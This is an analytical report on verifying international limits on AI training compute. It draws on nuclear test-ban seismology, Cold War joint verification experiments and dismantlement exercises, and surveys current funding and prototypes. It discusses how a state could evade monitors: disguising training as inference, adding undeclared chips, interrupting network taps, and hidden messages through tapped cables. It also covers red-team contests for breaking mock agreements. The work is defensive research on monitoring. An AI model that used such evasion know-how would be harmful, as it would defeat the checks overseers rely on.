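From 1981 to 1990 the United States accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations of the 150-kiloton limit. The accusations depended on the difference between the Soviet and Nevada test sites, because explosions of the same size produce different seismic magnitudes at each. By the published formulas, a legal Soviet test of 150 kilotons has a magnitude of 6.08, which in Nevada would indicate about 470 kilotons. The US Air Force's scientific reviewers agreed in 1977 that the estimates needed a correction, but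 they recommended only about half the correction that the data suggested. With half the correction, the legal test would still look like 265 kilotons.

Officials also misdescribed the remaining uncertainty. The government put the error at a factor of two, meaning that 95 per cent of measurements of a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Defence officials told Congress that the Soviet Union could therefore test at up to 300 kilotons, at least occasionally. But a 300-kiloton test had less than one chance in 40 of being measured at or below the 150-kiloton limit, and the chance of two such tests both doing so was less than one in 1,600 if the errors were independent. Combining measurements from three independent kinds of seismic wave would have cut the error from a factor of 2 to about 1.5.

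In 1979 the United States proposed putting an American seismic station in the Soviet city of Obninsk, but withdrew the offer after Moscow accepted. Later the Reagan administration promoted a method that measured a bomb's shock wave with a cable buried nearby. This worked only for announced tests, so it could not detect secret ones. A former defence official said that opponents of a complete ban valued the method because it would use up time. Van der Vink worked for a seismology consortium and Paine for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, so neither was neutral. But the official was describing his own former colleagues' strategy, which makes his account harder to dismiss.

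The change around 1990 was the end of the Cold War, not a breakthrough in seismology. The Soviet Union stopped testing in October 1990, and two years later the US Congress imposed a moratorium and set a date for ending American tests.

The timing of a comprehensive ban therefore seems to have depended mainly on politics, but negotiators needed research to have already produced usable verification methods. That is still a good reason to start early. In 1963 both leaders favoured a comprehensive ban, but the best method for identifying explosions had only just appeared. If Vela had begun five years sooner, opponents would have lost one of their main arguments, although the Senate might have rejected the treaty anyway.

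The finished network did not end disputes over suspected tests. In February 2026 an American official said that China had carried out a secret nuclear test in June 2020, citing a magnitude 2.75 event recorded by a station in Kazakhstan. The treaty's monitoring organisation replied that the signals were far below the 500-tonne level its network can detect, according to the Deccan Chronicle's *US Reveals New Details of Alleged Chinese Nuclear Test*. An expert at the Norwegian monitoring institute NORSAR said he could neither confirm nor deny a test, according to NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026). China denies the accusation. Neither China nor the United States has ratified the 1996 treaty, which is still not in force.

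The American official claimed that China had used decoupling, Latter's idea from 1959. On 30 September 2026, the United States set off conventional explosives underground to improve its detection of small nuclear tests. Trevithick (2026) reports in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* that the experiment imitated a decoupled nuclear explosion. Research on this form of evasion continues 67 years after Latter proposed it.

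### Seven months to the first missile inspection

Verification moved much faster under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in December 1987. It banned all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. The treaty took effect on 1 June 1988, and inspectors started work a month later. They counted missiles at bases, watched crews destroy them, and continuously monitored the gates of one missile plant in each country. By mid-1991 the two sides had destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles.

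The inspectors could start quickly because the job needed little new technology. A missile is metres long, and inspectors can measure it with a tape measure. Since the treaty banned the whole class, a single missile found after the deadline would be a violation, and the parties would not have to argue about magnitude or yield. The one complicated instrument, an X-ray scanner for missile containers leaving the Soviet factory, was not in use until 1990.

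The larger change was Moscow's growing willingness to accept inspections. In the early 1960s Soviet negotiators had treated a few inspections a year as espionage, but under Mikhail Gorbachev they let American inspectors live beside a missile factory. Washington, which had demanded very broad inspection rights, asked for narrower ones once it had to consider Soviet inspectors visiting American plants.

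### How far the comparison holds for AI

Companies that build AI verification tools have taken Vela as a model. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, for example, calls for the ambition that produced Vela and the 1988 joint experiment, in which the United States and the Soviet Union each measured one of the other's nuclear tests.

Unlike a computation, an underground explosion sends a signal across borders. When the Soviet Union carried out its first underground test in October 1961, six stations of the new worldwide network and one in Sweden recorded it without needing Soviet permission. Over the next 30 years, the two superpowers and other states conducted more than 1,500 underground tests, or about one a week. Richards and Zavales conclude that most of the great improvements in monitoring came from observing those tests, not from preparing for negotiations.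 Verifiers of AI training will have no such stream of foreign examples. Even finished network taps would be useless abroad until the other state let someone install them.

AI researchers have the advantage of being able to make their own examples cheaply. At the price assumed earlier, the $3.2 million that Vela's planners allowed for one cavity would buy a dozen eight-chip H100 servers, even without adjusting for inflation. A red team could run thousands of disguised training jobs on them, though it would still have to guess which tricks a foreign state would use.

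The pace of change in AI is a bigger problem. A kiloton meant the same in 1996 as in 1958, so every improvement in seismology kept its value. A compute limit weakens as algorithms improve, and Daley points out that models can also gain abilities without a new training run, by computing for longer when they answer. If AI verification took a decade to meet today's standard, as seismology took to meet the 1963 standard, today's standard might no longer matter by then. Daley wants joint testing in short cycles that researchers can revise. He also notes that the Group of Scientific Experts worked for two decades within an existing arms-control system.

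Secrecy also makes AI harder to monitor than nuclear testing. Seismic recordings show where a test took place and roughly how large it was, but little about the bomb's design. Records of chip use might show how a laboratory schedules its experiments or how quickly a state could mobilise its computers. Daley argues that better analysis would extract more secrets from the same records, so states would hand over less, and critics would cite the gaps to demand more access. No AI agreement has yet tested this argument, but the Soviet complaints about espionage in 1963 followed a similar logic.

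The dispute over three or seven inspections probably applies most directly to AI verification. Even the best power records that Kimpson and colleagues studied could fail to reveal the work of about 5,900 chips at the example site. Supporters of an agreement could call that a small gap for other checks to cover, while opponents could call it a loophole. Governments could limit this argument by agreeing, before they see the test results, on how large a violation they need to detect, how quickly and with what probability.

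The missile treaty is a better guide for the simpler checks, such as counting chips and guarding gates. These checks would still be a much larger task, since the world has about 20 million frontier AI chips, compared with fewer than 2,700 missiles under the treaty. Having a banned missile was also a violation, while a compute limit would let states own chips and restrict only how they used them.

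## What can trial inspections and joint exercises teach before a treaty?

The American and Soviet governments argued for much of the 1980s about how well they could measure each other's nuclear tests. Two trials gave them better evidence. Private scientists set up seismic stations near the main Soviet test site in 1986, and in 1988 each government let the other measure one of its explosions from a few metres away.

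### Six weeks to the first station

On 28 May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), the environmental group Paine worked for, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to place three seismic stations around the main nuclear test site in each country. American university researchers set up the first one in Kazakhstan on 9 July (Berger et al., *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program*, 1987). NRDC estimated the first year's cost at $2.4 million in its *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986). It expected the permanent instruments, in boreholes about 90 metres deep, to detect explosions of only a few tons at the site.

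Both governments limited what the scientists could do. Washington would let Soviet seismologists visit the proposed American sites only if they also watched a demonstration of the method it preferred for measuring explosions. Moscow made the Americans in Kazakhstan switch off their equipment before each nuclear test. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Atomic Test Expected Soon*, these shutdowns had become so predictable by spring 1987 that an NRDC lawyer could tell reporters to expect a test within days.

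A state that switched off a network tap before a secret AI job would give away the job's timing in the same way. It could hide the timing by switching off the tap for three days every week, but the verifier would then miss 43 per cent of the site's activity. An agreement would have to specify how often and for how long a host may interrupt monitoring.

The stations still produced useful data. In September 1987 the two teams set off three large chemical explosions, which let them measure how well seismic waves travelled through the local rock without recording a nuclear test.

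Their political effect is harder to judge. Amramina and Pilipenko, in *Советско-американский проект*, credit the project with restarting stalled negotiations. NRDC thought it had helped persuade the House of Representatives to vote in August 1986 to stop funding most nuclear tests for a year, although Congress later dropped the measure. But in 1987 the White House rejected a proposal for 12 government-run stations in the Soviet Union while, as van der Vink and Paine point out, criticising seismologists for having no data from there.

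### One explosion, two methods

The United States preferred its buried-cable method, CORRTEX. Engineers drill a second hole about ten metres from the bomb and lower a cable into it. The shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and instruments record how fast the cable shortens. Analysts calculate the yield from that speed and the properties of the rock.

The method's estimates depend on the measured distance between bomb and cable and on which data analysts use. For a test near 150 kilotons, an error of one metre in that distance changes the estimate by about 50 kilotons. For Piledriver, a 62-kiloton American test, averaging the estimates over 4.5 milliseconds of data gives 110 kilotons, while averaging over a slightly shorter stretch gives 60. American analysts knew which stretch to use because they had measured similar explosions before.

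The Soviet government preferred seismic measurements and feared that Americans working so close to a bomb would learn the bomb's secrets. It dropped that objection in December 1987, and the two governments agreed to try both methods. Under the agreement, any method that proved accurate would become part of the verification rules for the 150-kiloton limit, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S.-Soviet Pact Calls for Joint Blast Verification System Tests*.

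The Joint Verification Experiment consisted of an explosion in Nevada on 17 August 1988 and another in Kazakhstan on 14 September. In Nevada, CORRTEX measured about 155 to 163 kilotons, which would have put the American test over the limit. The Soviet news agency TASS reported that the seismic stations Washington distrusted had measured 140 kilotons, which was within the limit.

The two results were compatible. The Reagan administration claimed that CORRTEX was accurate to within a factor of 1.3, so a 140-kiloton test could give a reading between 108 and 182 kilotons. But the episode showed both governments that an honest state testing near a limit will sometimes appear to exceed it. Sykes and Ekstrom (1989) calculated a yield of 113 kilotons for the Kazakh explosion from seismic waves, using calibration curves from earlier work, in *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations*.

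The experiment did not settle which method was better. The 1990 protocol to the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty let the verifying side use either method, or both, for any test with a planned yield above 50 kilotons. For tests planned above 35 kilotons, it could inspect the site and take rock samples. The protocol also set detailed rules for working near another country's nuclear device, and several of them would suit a data centre.

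| Rule in the 1990 protocol | Worry | Possible AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| The verifier brings two identical sets of equipment; the host picks one for use and inspects the other for up to 30 days | Hidden spying functions | Pairs of identical network taps |
| A device from the host blocks signals unrelated to the yield | Secrets leaking through the sensor cable | A filter on the tap's output |
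| Both sides seal the recording cabins when the verifier's staff are away | Tampering | Two seals on each equipment cabinet |
| The verifier makes two identical copies of the data, and the host picks one | Altered or extra data | Matching sets of hashes for both sides |

The first rule lets the host take one device apart without damaging the one in use. Suppose a verifier brings ten pairs of taps and hides a bug in one tap of each pair. If the host inspects one tap from each pair at random and can recognise a bug, the chance that it finds none is 1 in 1,024. If the verifier bugged both taps in every pair, every inspection would be a chance to find a bug. The rule does not help against a bug that no inspection can reveal.

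The protocol also let the countries keep practicing. If either carried out fewer than two tests above 50 kilotons in any of the first five years, the other could still use CORRTEX on two of that country's largest tests, to build confidence and improve its own remote monitoring.

People disagree about how much the experiment achieved. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation says the experiment's success led to the treaty's ratification in 1990. Van der Vink and Paine think politics had caused most of the delay. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*, Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team in Nevada, thought the main result was the chance to talk to American nuclear physicists.

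These views fit together reasonably well. The experiment showed that foreign inspectors could work beside a nuclear device, and it gave negotiators tested procedures to write into the protocols, which are dated 1 June 1990, less than 21 months after the second explosion. But the experiment could not make either government want a stricter treaty. It also did not settle what the public could know, since the United States refused to release its data on the Kazakh test although the Soviet Union had reportedly agreed.

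### Notepads, red lights and borrowed roles

Inspectors who check the dismantling of a nuclear warhead must confirm that it is real without learning how it works. Britain and Norway began planning a rehearsal of such an inspection in 2007, with the research group VERTIC as an independent observer. Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010) describes the main exercise, which took place in Norway in June 2009. Preparing it took about two years, including a practice visit in December 2008.

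The two countries swapped roles. Norway, which has no nuclear weapons, played "Torland", a nuclear power that had promised to dismantle its ten remaining bombs. Britain played "Luvania", a country without nuclear weapons, whose inspectors followed one of the bombs through dismantlement. The swap let each side see the problem from the other's position. It also protected real secrets, because the mock bomb contained radioactive cobalt and the Norwegian hosts had no weapon designs to reveal.

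Under Torland's strict access rules, inspectors gave up their phones and watches, passed through a metal detector and notionally changed into clothes supplied by the hosts. Escorts stayed with them, and covers hid sensitive objects. The hosts issued numbered notepads before each visit to the secure area and read the notes afterwards. Torland's own staff took the measurements and attached the seals while the inspectors watched.

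For the most sensitive measurement, the two countries had built an "information barrier", a radiation detector connected to a simple computer. It showed a green light if a sealed container held the declared material and a red light if not, then deleted the data. A mutually trusted cluster would do much the same for AI.

Both prototypes worked, but the exercise left out the difficult step of checking whether anyone had tampered with the equipment used in the secure area, all of which the hosts supplied. Even the simple task of sweeping rooms, people and containers for hidden radioactive material was very slow, although the exercise involved only one bomb at one site. An AI exercise should record how many hours each check takes, because a method that works on one rack may need too many inspectors for a large data centre.

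The United States and Britain held a similar exercise in 2010 and 2011, in which both played nuclear powers. *Review of the U.S.-U.K. Warhead Monitored Dismantlement Exercise* (Hauck and Russell, 2016) describes how the fictional states of Tachonia and Avalonia negotiated the equipment, then the procedures, before Tachonia's inspectors monitored the dismantling of an Avalonian warhead. The Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* concludes that events can easily disrupt participants' confidence in the process. By 2015, confidence in verification had become one of three research areas in the British-Norwegian programme, alongside access rules and information barriers.

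Trial inspections have also supported larger treaties. Before negotiators finished the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1992, governments ran practice inspections at chemical plants to learn how a company could show what it made without revealing trade secrets. The organisation behind the 1996 test-ban treaty can't carry out real on-site inspections until the treaty enters into force, so it rehearses them. In 2014 its inspectors spent about five weeks in Jordan looking for signs of a simulated nuclear test.

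### Who should do the inspecting?

Planners of an exercise also have to decide whom the inspectors represent. In April 2026, researchers at a two-day event run by Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre analysed 99 verification mechanisms from 33 treaties concluded between 1959 and 2015. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, sorts the mechanisms into three models. States can inspect each other, create a new organisation to do it, or give the job to an existing one, such as the International Atomic Energy Agency.

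The study found that organisations supplied the inspectors for 47.4 per cent of mechanisms in multilateral treaties and 4.9 per cent in treaties between two countries. These percentages are consistent with counts of 18 out of 38 mechanisms and 3 out of 61. Organisations were also eight to nine times as likely as states to use remote monitoring, such as continuously running cameras and sensors.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues conclude that a multilateral AI treaty would need a new inspectorate that relies mainly on continuous monitoring of computing, with visits as a backup. This makes practical sense, since dozens of states could hardly all inspect one another. The figures give weaker support for an inspectorate, because more than half of the multilateral mechanisms did not use an organisation's inspectors. The data also describe what states agreed to, so a common arrangement could still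 be poor at detecting cheating.

An AI inspectorate would struggle to recruit specialists. Nuclear and chemical inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. An exercise could measure how much a shortage of specialists would matter by giving the same task to a team of ordinary inspectors and a team of AI specialists.

They also suggest that unusual computing activity should automatically trigger a special inspection, because states have historically been reluctant to demand such inspections of countries with powerful allies. Governments would not have to make an accusation, but every false alarm could send inspectors to an innocent site, so the trigger would need testing before anyone adopted it.

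If past practice holds, two rivals that agree to a limit would inspect each other. An exercise should therefore have its teams swap roles halfway through, so that each team both inspects and is inspected.

### Thirty hidden violations

A first AI exercise could use 128 H100s, which would cost about $4 million at the price assumed earlier. The host would declare that the chips are used only to answer customers' questions. Because the chips would need about 50 years to reach 10²⁶ operations, the exercise would set a limit of 10²¹. At the speed assumed earlier, all 128 chips could reach this limit in 4.3 hours, and 32 of them could reach it in about 17 hours.

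The inspectors begin with a list of the equipment. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) proposes reports that cover chips, servers, memory, storage, networking and cooling, modelled on the lists of nuclear material that states give the IAEA. Krawec rates the idea as hard to introduce soon because no international body could demand such reports. In an exercise, a referee can require them.

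The exercise runs for 60 days. On 30 of them, chosen at random, the referee has a red team break the rule, for instance by disguising training as inference or adding chips that are not on the list. The other 30 days are clean. The inspectors don't know how many days of each kind to expect. Before the first day, the referee gives both teams a hash of the schedule, so nobody can later claim that the referee changed it.

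Suppose that the inspectors catch all 30 violations. If their true miss rate is *p*, the chance of a perfect score is (1 − *p*)³⁰. The highest miss rate that would still produce a perfect score 5 per cent of the time is

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095.

The exercise would therefore show, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the inspectors miss fewer than about 10 per cent of such violations. A single miss would raise that limit to about 15 per cent. To show a miss rate below 1 per cent, the inspectors would have to catch about 300 violations in a row. An exercise using ten clusters of 128 chips could stage that many in 60 days, and the hardware would cost about $40 million.

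A perfect score is also weak evidence about any individual trick. If the red team used five tricks six times each, the inspectors could still miss up to 39 per cent of violations that use any given trick. A disguise that gets past a power sensor once will probably get past it again, so a real state would repeat it until it had finished its training run. The red team should therefore try many different tricks, and the referee should repeat any that succeeds to find out how reliably it works.

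Counting only detections would reward inspectors who raised the alarm every day, so the referee also scores the 30 clean days. Even if the inspectors raised no false alarms on those days, their true false-alarm rate could be almost 10 per cent, or about 35 false accusations a year at one small site. Long runs without cheating would give a better estimate, and they take little effort because no red team has to devise violations.

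The third score measures leaked secrets. Before the exercise, the host invents 20 facts about its model and customers. Afterwards, the inspectors take a multiple-choice test on them, with four options per question. Guessing would give about five correct answers, and would give ten or more only 1.4 per cent of the time, so a score of ten or more would suggest that the checks leaked information. But inspectors might do badly on purpose to hide what they had learned, so the referee should also give their notes and data to an independent team.

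Both sides should agree on the analysis and the criteria for passing before they start. Otherwise, each could choose the figures that suited it. Different parts of the Piledriver data, for example, gave yields of either 110 or 60 kilotons. Both sides should also agree in advance to publish the results, including the failures, to avoid another dispute like the one over the Kazakh data.

A scaled-down exercise would leave out some of the hardest problems. It could not show whether inspectors would find a secret site or cope with thousands of repairs, or whether their methods would withstand a national laboratory that spent years trying to defeat them.

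### What has been tried by late 2026

The trials announced so far mostly test equipment. Amodo is building a pilot that combines network taps with DiFR on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips, and the start-up Lucid Computing runs a testbed where a government-funded red team attacks verification methods. Cankaya wants critics to attack his design on paper before anyone tries it in a laboratory, which takes little effort and can find the obvious flaws. None of these projects has two governments inspect each other.

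Governments have held exercises about AI for other purposes. The American cybersecurity agency CISA ran a four-hour tabletop exercise with companies on responding to a cyberattack involving an AI system, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Conducts First AI Cyber Incident Response Exercise*.

Government institutes have also tested AI models together. In late 2024 the American and British AI safety institutes jointly evaluated Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, and a wider network of institutes has run shared tests to compare methods. Through these projects, governments learn to agree on how to run tests and interpret the results, which they would need to do under any treaty that required safety tests. But the tests measure what a model can do when its developer cooperates, and they would not reveal whether the developer was training a much larger model elsewhere.

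The institutes could turn one of these joint evaluations into a small test of verification. On some days, a referee would secretly replace the agreed model with an altered version, and the institutes would have to identify those days without seeing the weights.

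## Who is paying for the work, and who is building prototypes?

Trial inspections need equipment, but the known budgets for AI verification are small. In 2024 donors planned about $4.6 million in grants for one approach, FlexHEG, and a 2025 call for proposals offered up to $10 million for verification hardware. Investors have since put larger sums into start-ups, but these companies sell only part of what an agreement would need.

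### Promised money and spent money

Most of the published figures are for planned grants. The donors in the main FlexHEG round were Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype; the entrepreneur Blake Borgeson; and the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that works on risks from AI. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024) lists the grants the donors expected to make and warns that some might not happen. FLI's *2024 Grants* marks that year's funds as allocated, but FLI's share of the round was only $1 million. Longterm Wiki, which compiles grant records, lists a separate grant from Tallinn to the company Saturn Data.

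Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors on threats from AI, pandemics and nuclear weapons, issued the 2025 call. Its *Request for Proposals on Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms (HEMs)* gives the range Longview expected to award, not the amount it awarded.

Two start-ups have raised more. CTech reported that Attestable, the Israeli company that makes cryptographic proofs, raised $20 million. According to Nexithon Technologies' *Lucid Computing's $13M Bet* (2026), Lucid closed its first large funding round on 4 November 2026, though investors may not have bought all the shares.

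| Who pays | Amount | Date | Purpose | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tallinn, FLI and Borgeson | $4.1 million | 2024 | FlexHEG research | Expected grants |
| Tallinn | $0.5 million | 2024 | FlexHEG prototype at Saturn Data | Listed as a grant |
| Longview | $2–10 million | 2025 | Verification hardware, enclosures, red-teaming | Planned range; call closed |
| Attestable's investors | $20 million | By late 2026 | Cryptographic proofs of AI work | Reported as raised |
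| Lucid's investors | $13 million | November 2026 | Product development, client work, a verification cluster | Announced; possibly not all paid |

Companies were to receive most of the $4.1 million. Earendil was to get $1.34 million for projects on security layers and standards, Amodo $1.23 million, and TamperSec $0.46 million. Four American universities were to share about $1 million. Amodo's grant was for general support and did not require the firm to work on FlexHEG. Its main pilot now uses network taps and recomputation instead.

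Longview Philanthropy wanted devices that could be in use within one to five years, preferably through a firmware update or a retrofit. Its call asked for location checks accurate to 100–500 km, enclosures for Nvidia chips, and teams to attack both. Longview also considered spending $2 million to $10 million to start an organisation that would produce a working FlexHEG in two to three years, which is near the optimistic end of Scher and Thiergart's estimate. It directed more than $50 million in 2025, but that total covers all its causes and doesn't show how much went to verification.

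These are small sums for the task. Project Vela's spending on seismology averaged about $20 million a year before 1970. The FlexHEG round would have covered about eleven weeks of that, and less after adjusting for inflation. Scher and Thiergart's "medium" difficulty rating allows for up to 200 experts working for a year. If each expert cost $200,000, one such mechanism could cost up to $40 million.

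### Larger budgets for nearby problems

AI companies are spending far more on having outsiders evaluate their models. In September 2026, Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each committed at least $1 billion over five years to "embedded evaluation", in which independent evaluators will work inside AI companies with access similar to an employee's (Reuters, *Anthropic and Accenture to partner in frontier AI models evaluation*, 2026). At $400 million a year, the two companies would together spend as much as the whole FlexHEG round in under four days. But this method depends on a company willingly giving evaluators access, which a rival state would be unlikely to do.

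The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds work that verification researchers might be able to use. Its Safeguarded AI programme has £59 million for using AI to model and verify critical computer systems, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*. The programme currently offers £2.5 million to £3.5 million per team for cybersecurity products, which a red team attacks. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2* lists hardware security as a possible application, and ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* says the programme's director, Nora Ammann, has worked on hardware guarantees and safety claims between parties that do not trust each other.

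A second ARIA project, the Scaling Inference Lab, will build rack-sized AI systems on which start-ups can demonstrate new hardware. *Scaling Compute* puts the lab's budget at £50 million from ARIA and £20 million from a government department. Verification researchers badly need access to racks like these, but the lab's purpose is to help new chipmakers compete.

OpenAI and Microsoft have made pledges to the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, according to a government announcement republished by Granted AI. The project studies how to keep AI systems safe and under control, not how states could check on one another. The institute's pilot of confidential evaluations, described earlier, is closer to verification.

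In the United States, the Hewlett Foundation (2026) aims to give $100 million by 2031 for work on AI, biotechnology and quantum computing. A verification team could apply, but it would compete with many other kinds of security work.

### Two pilots on working chips

Amodo is building its recomputation pilot, which combines network taps with DiFR, on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. This combination is well suited to checking the claim that a server is running a particular model, such as one that has passed agreed safety tests. Amodo's account of the pilot gives no results and does not commit the pilot to checking one specific claim.

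The firm also works on hashing network packets, analysing power use, designing taps and wiping memory. A recomputation system needs most of these, but it also needs a mutually trusted cluster, which Amodo doesn't list. As long as one firm runs both the servers and the checks, a good result would show that the method works on real equipment, but not that it withstands a hostile owner. The most useful figures from the pilot would be how often honest replies fail the check, how much traffic the taps miss, and how much the equipment slows the servers.

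Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a testbed that includes a red team. The first configuration has two servers with eight H100s each, about $500,000 of hardware at the price assumed earlier. Lucid fits verification equipment to the servers and tests it against three claims, including one about where the computation takes place and one that the cluster ran only inference during a reporting period. Each claim determines which mechanisms Lucid combines, what evidence may leave the building and what the red team tries to break.

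The institute that hosts the testbed supplies the red team, which has government funding. It writes the test plan, which Lucid doesn't see in advance. Before testing starts, the two sides agree on publication rules that require them to publish failures as well as successes. This arrangement is a good answer to the worry that a company selling verification would test its own product gently. Amodo's account also describes this project but includes no results from it.

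Two servers with 16 chips in total are enough for a fair test of a location check, because each chip responds to the landmark server separately. They would provide much weaker evidence about checks for hidden training, because they cannot reproduce the traffic and constant repairs of a large cluster.

Lucid Computing also has a test space in a working data centre in Sunnyvale, California. Its *AI Infrastructure Field Guide* offers free access to qualified researchers who commit to publishing their findings. The space has one cabinet and a fibre link to Lucid's research equipment, but no guaranteed GPUs. A team could learn how to install a tap or power sensor without disrupting maintenance, but might have no AI workload to monitor.

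Lucid sells a signed receipt for each inference, which it calls an AI Passport. The receipt records the model, the results of policy checks and the machine that did the work. It relies on confidential computing from Intel and Nvidia, so it is as vulnerable to a state as those chips are. Nexithon Technologies points out that the strongest guarantees require one operator to control the whole system, which is one reason Lucid rents out its own computers. That arrangement works for a customer who trusts Lucid, but under a treaty the operator would be the party that the verifier is checking.

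### A first product that most researchers could accept

About 40 people met in Berkeley, California, for a two-day workshop initiated by FLI. They came from companies, think tanks, universities and non-profits, and some worked independently. Cankaya reports in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* that they mostly agreed on the first product to build. The prover would declare its workloads, and the verifier would check them with devices fitted outside the chips and a verification cluster that can send out very little data. The design should work between great powers without either having to trust the other's chips.

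This approach differs from FlexHEG, which the 2024 donors had chosen and which depends on a new secure processor that both sides accept. The Berkeley design looks like the better choice for an early agreement because it covers chips already installed, and researchers can build small versions from parts available today.

The workshop participants still disagreed on technical questions, such as whether to use programmable network cards, which would make experiments with taps easier, or user-configurable FPGAs, which offer better security. The strictest security standards for AI companies could also require them to encrypt traffic inside the data centre, and a verifier cannot re-run a job from encrypted traffic alone. The participants discussed ways around this problem and how to move confidential data into the verification cluster without exposing it on the way.

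The AI safety organisations FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety brought together more than 100 researchers and engineers for a larger meeting, the AViD workshop, in San Francisco on 17 May 2026. *AViD Workshop 2026*, FAR.AI's summary of the day, covers confidential computing, zero-knowledge proofs, recomputation, analog sensors and formal verification, which uses mathematics to prove that software or hardware does what its designers specified.

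Much of the discussion concerned how to prove which version of a model is running. This seemed feasible with current methods, and AI developers have their own reasons to want such proof, such as detecting an employee who tampers with a model. Anthropic had already promised a prototype and released FlashProve six months later. Verifying a limit of 10²⁶ operations would require evidence about the amount of computation used in training, which the summary lists as a direction for future research.

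The workshop also came with offers of money and jobs. The organisers invited applications for quick research grants, and Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder, ran an incubator for people who wanted to start or join an organisation. The Institute for Progress (IFP) offered $10,000 for each winning research proposal, plus help finding funding and a team. Amodo, Lucid and RAND were all hiring people to build prototypes. These offers could bring newcomers into the field, but a promising project would soon need much more than $10,000.

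### What the Institute for Progress asked for

In August 2026 IFP published 23 recommendations to help the United States prepare for automated AI research, and several of them would speed up verification. IFP's main complaint is that no organisation is responsible for having the tools ready when governments need them. It wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, to lead a consortium with industry. It also recommends a budget of at least $84 million a year for all of CAISI's work.

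It is unclear whether any US agency has acted on the verification proposals. The table compares each proposal with existing projects. Most of these projects are private, and they cover only a small part of each proposal. DARPA is the Pentagon's research agency, and the National Science Foundation (NSF) funds basic research.

| Proposal | What it would provide | Closest existing effort |
|---|---|---|
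| Verification consortium | Shared goals, deadlines and direct grants | The two workshops and AViD's research grants |
| Hardware testbeds | Equipment that outside teams can use, alter and break | Lucid's H100 servers and Sunnyvale cabinet |
| Prizes | Rewards for solving set problems or beating other teams' checks | Longview's request for security competitions |
| Fully verifiable data centre | A complete system running advanced AI at a reasonable cost | Lucid's planned verification cluster |
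| DARPA and NSF programmes | Complete prototypes from DARPA, basic science from the NSF | No announced counterpart among the projects above |

One of the two kinds of prize IFP proposes is a simple contest, which would reward teams for a well-defined result, such as identifying workloads from sensor readings or speeding up cryptographic proofs. Funders would pay only for success, so they would risk little money. But entrants would have to supply their own equipment, which would favour companies and laboratories that already own it.

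The more ambitious contest would give each team a budget and a cluster drawing less than 1 megawatt. Teams would sign mock agreements about how they use their chips, and could win prizes for breaking an agreement unnoticed or proving that another team had broken one. At 1.3 kW per chip, a cluster could have up to about 770 H100s, worth $24 million at the price assumed earlier. IFP therefore hopes AI companies will donate the equipment.

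Contests that pay people to cheat are a good way to find tricks the designers never considered, though a state would have far longer to develop such tricks than a contest allows. IFP wants intelligence agencies to help attack the verifiable data centre, which would be a harder test.

A philanthropic organisation could run the consortium alone, but IFP expects government involvement to be crucial. Government could persuade competing companies to cooperate, explain which limits diplomats might want to verify, and give the technology more credibility. That credibility may not extend to China, which would have good reason to suspect a device that American intelligence agencies had helped to test, and might accept it only after its own engineers had examined it. IFP separately recommends using the US–China dialogue on AI to prepare verification measures, which would give those engineers an earlier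 chance to examine the device.

### Work without a customer

Businesses will pay to know which model answered them or where their data went, but they have little reason to pay for proof that a rival state's chips were not used for secret training. IFP similarly argues that DARPA should be involved because most verification technology is too far from being a commercial product for industry to develop alone.

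None of the budgets above is explicitly for a mutually trusted cluster, though the Berkeley design depends on one. Lucid plans to spend part of its new money on a verification cluster, but a single company would own it, and two rival states would still have to inspect and secure their own. None of the funders has announced money for a trial in which two governments inspect each other. The red team at Lucid's testbed has government money, but no published figure shows whether its resources are close to those of a national laboratory.

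The grants also don't fund the methods with the shortest lead times. Registries, trained inspectors and whistleblower programmes need staff, legal work and practice, whereas the 2024 and 2025 philanthropic rounds were for hardware. Governments may expect to pay for inspectors once they have an agreement, but training would then start only after it was signed.

Some of the gaps would be cheap to start filling. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* estimates that a demonstration version of its gateway, which is meant to stop hidden messages leaving through tapped cables, would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. Five engineers working for six months would cost $500,000 at the salary assumed above, the same as Tallinn's grant to Saturn Data. A version that could withstand attacks by a state would cost much more.

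Money alone would not end the shortage of people. Cankaya says the field is short of both talent and funding, and IFP's count of barely 50 people supports this. He is looking for FPGA engineers, optical chip specialists, arms-control veterans and people who build equipment for high-speed trading. Most of them have well-paid work elsewhere, so a one-year grant may not persuade them to move.

### Are Chinese groups building the same tools?

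The little public evidence suggests that researchers in mainland China are not working on verification, at least for treaties. Participants at the Berkeley workshop saw an emerging AI safety community there, but judged that a community working on treaty verification was "essentially nonexistent". This is the impression of one workshop, and its participants could not have known about secret government work. They also discussed when and how to include Chinese researchers.

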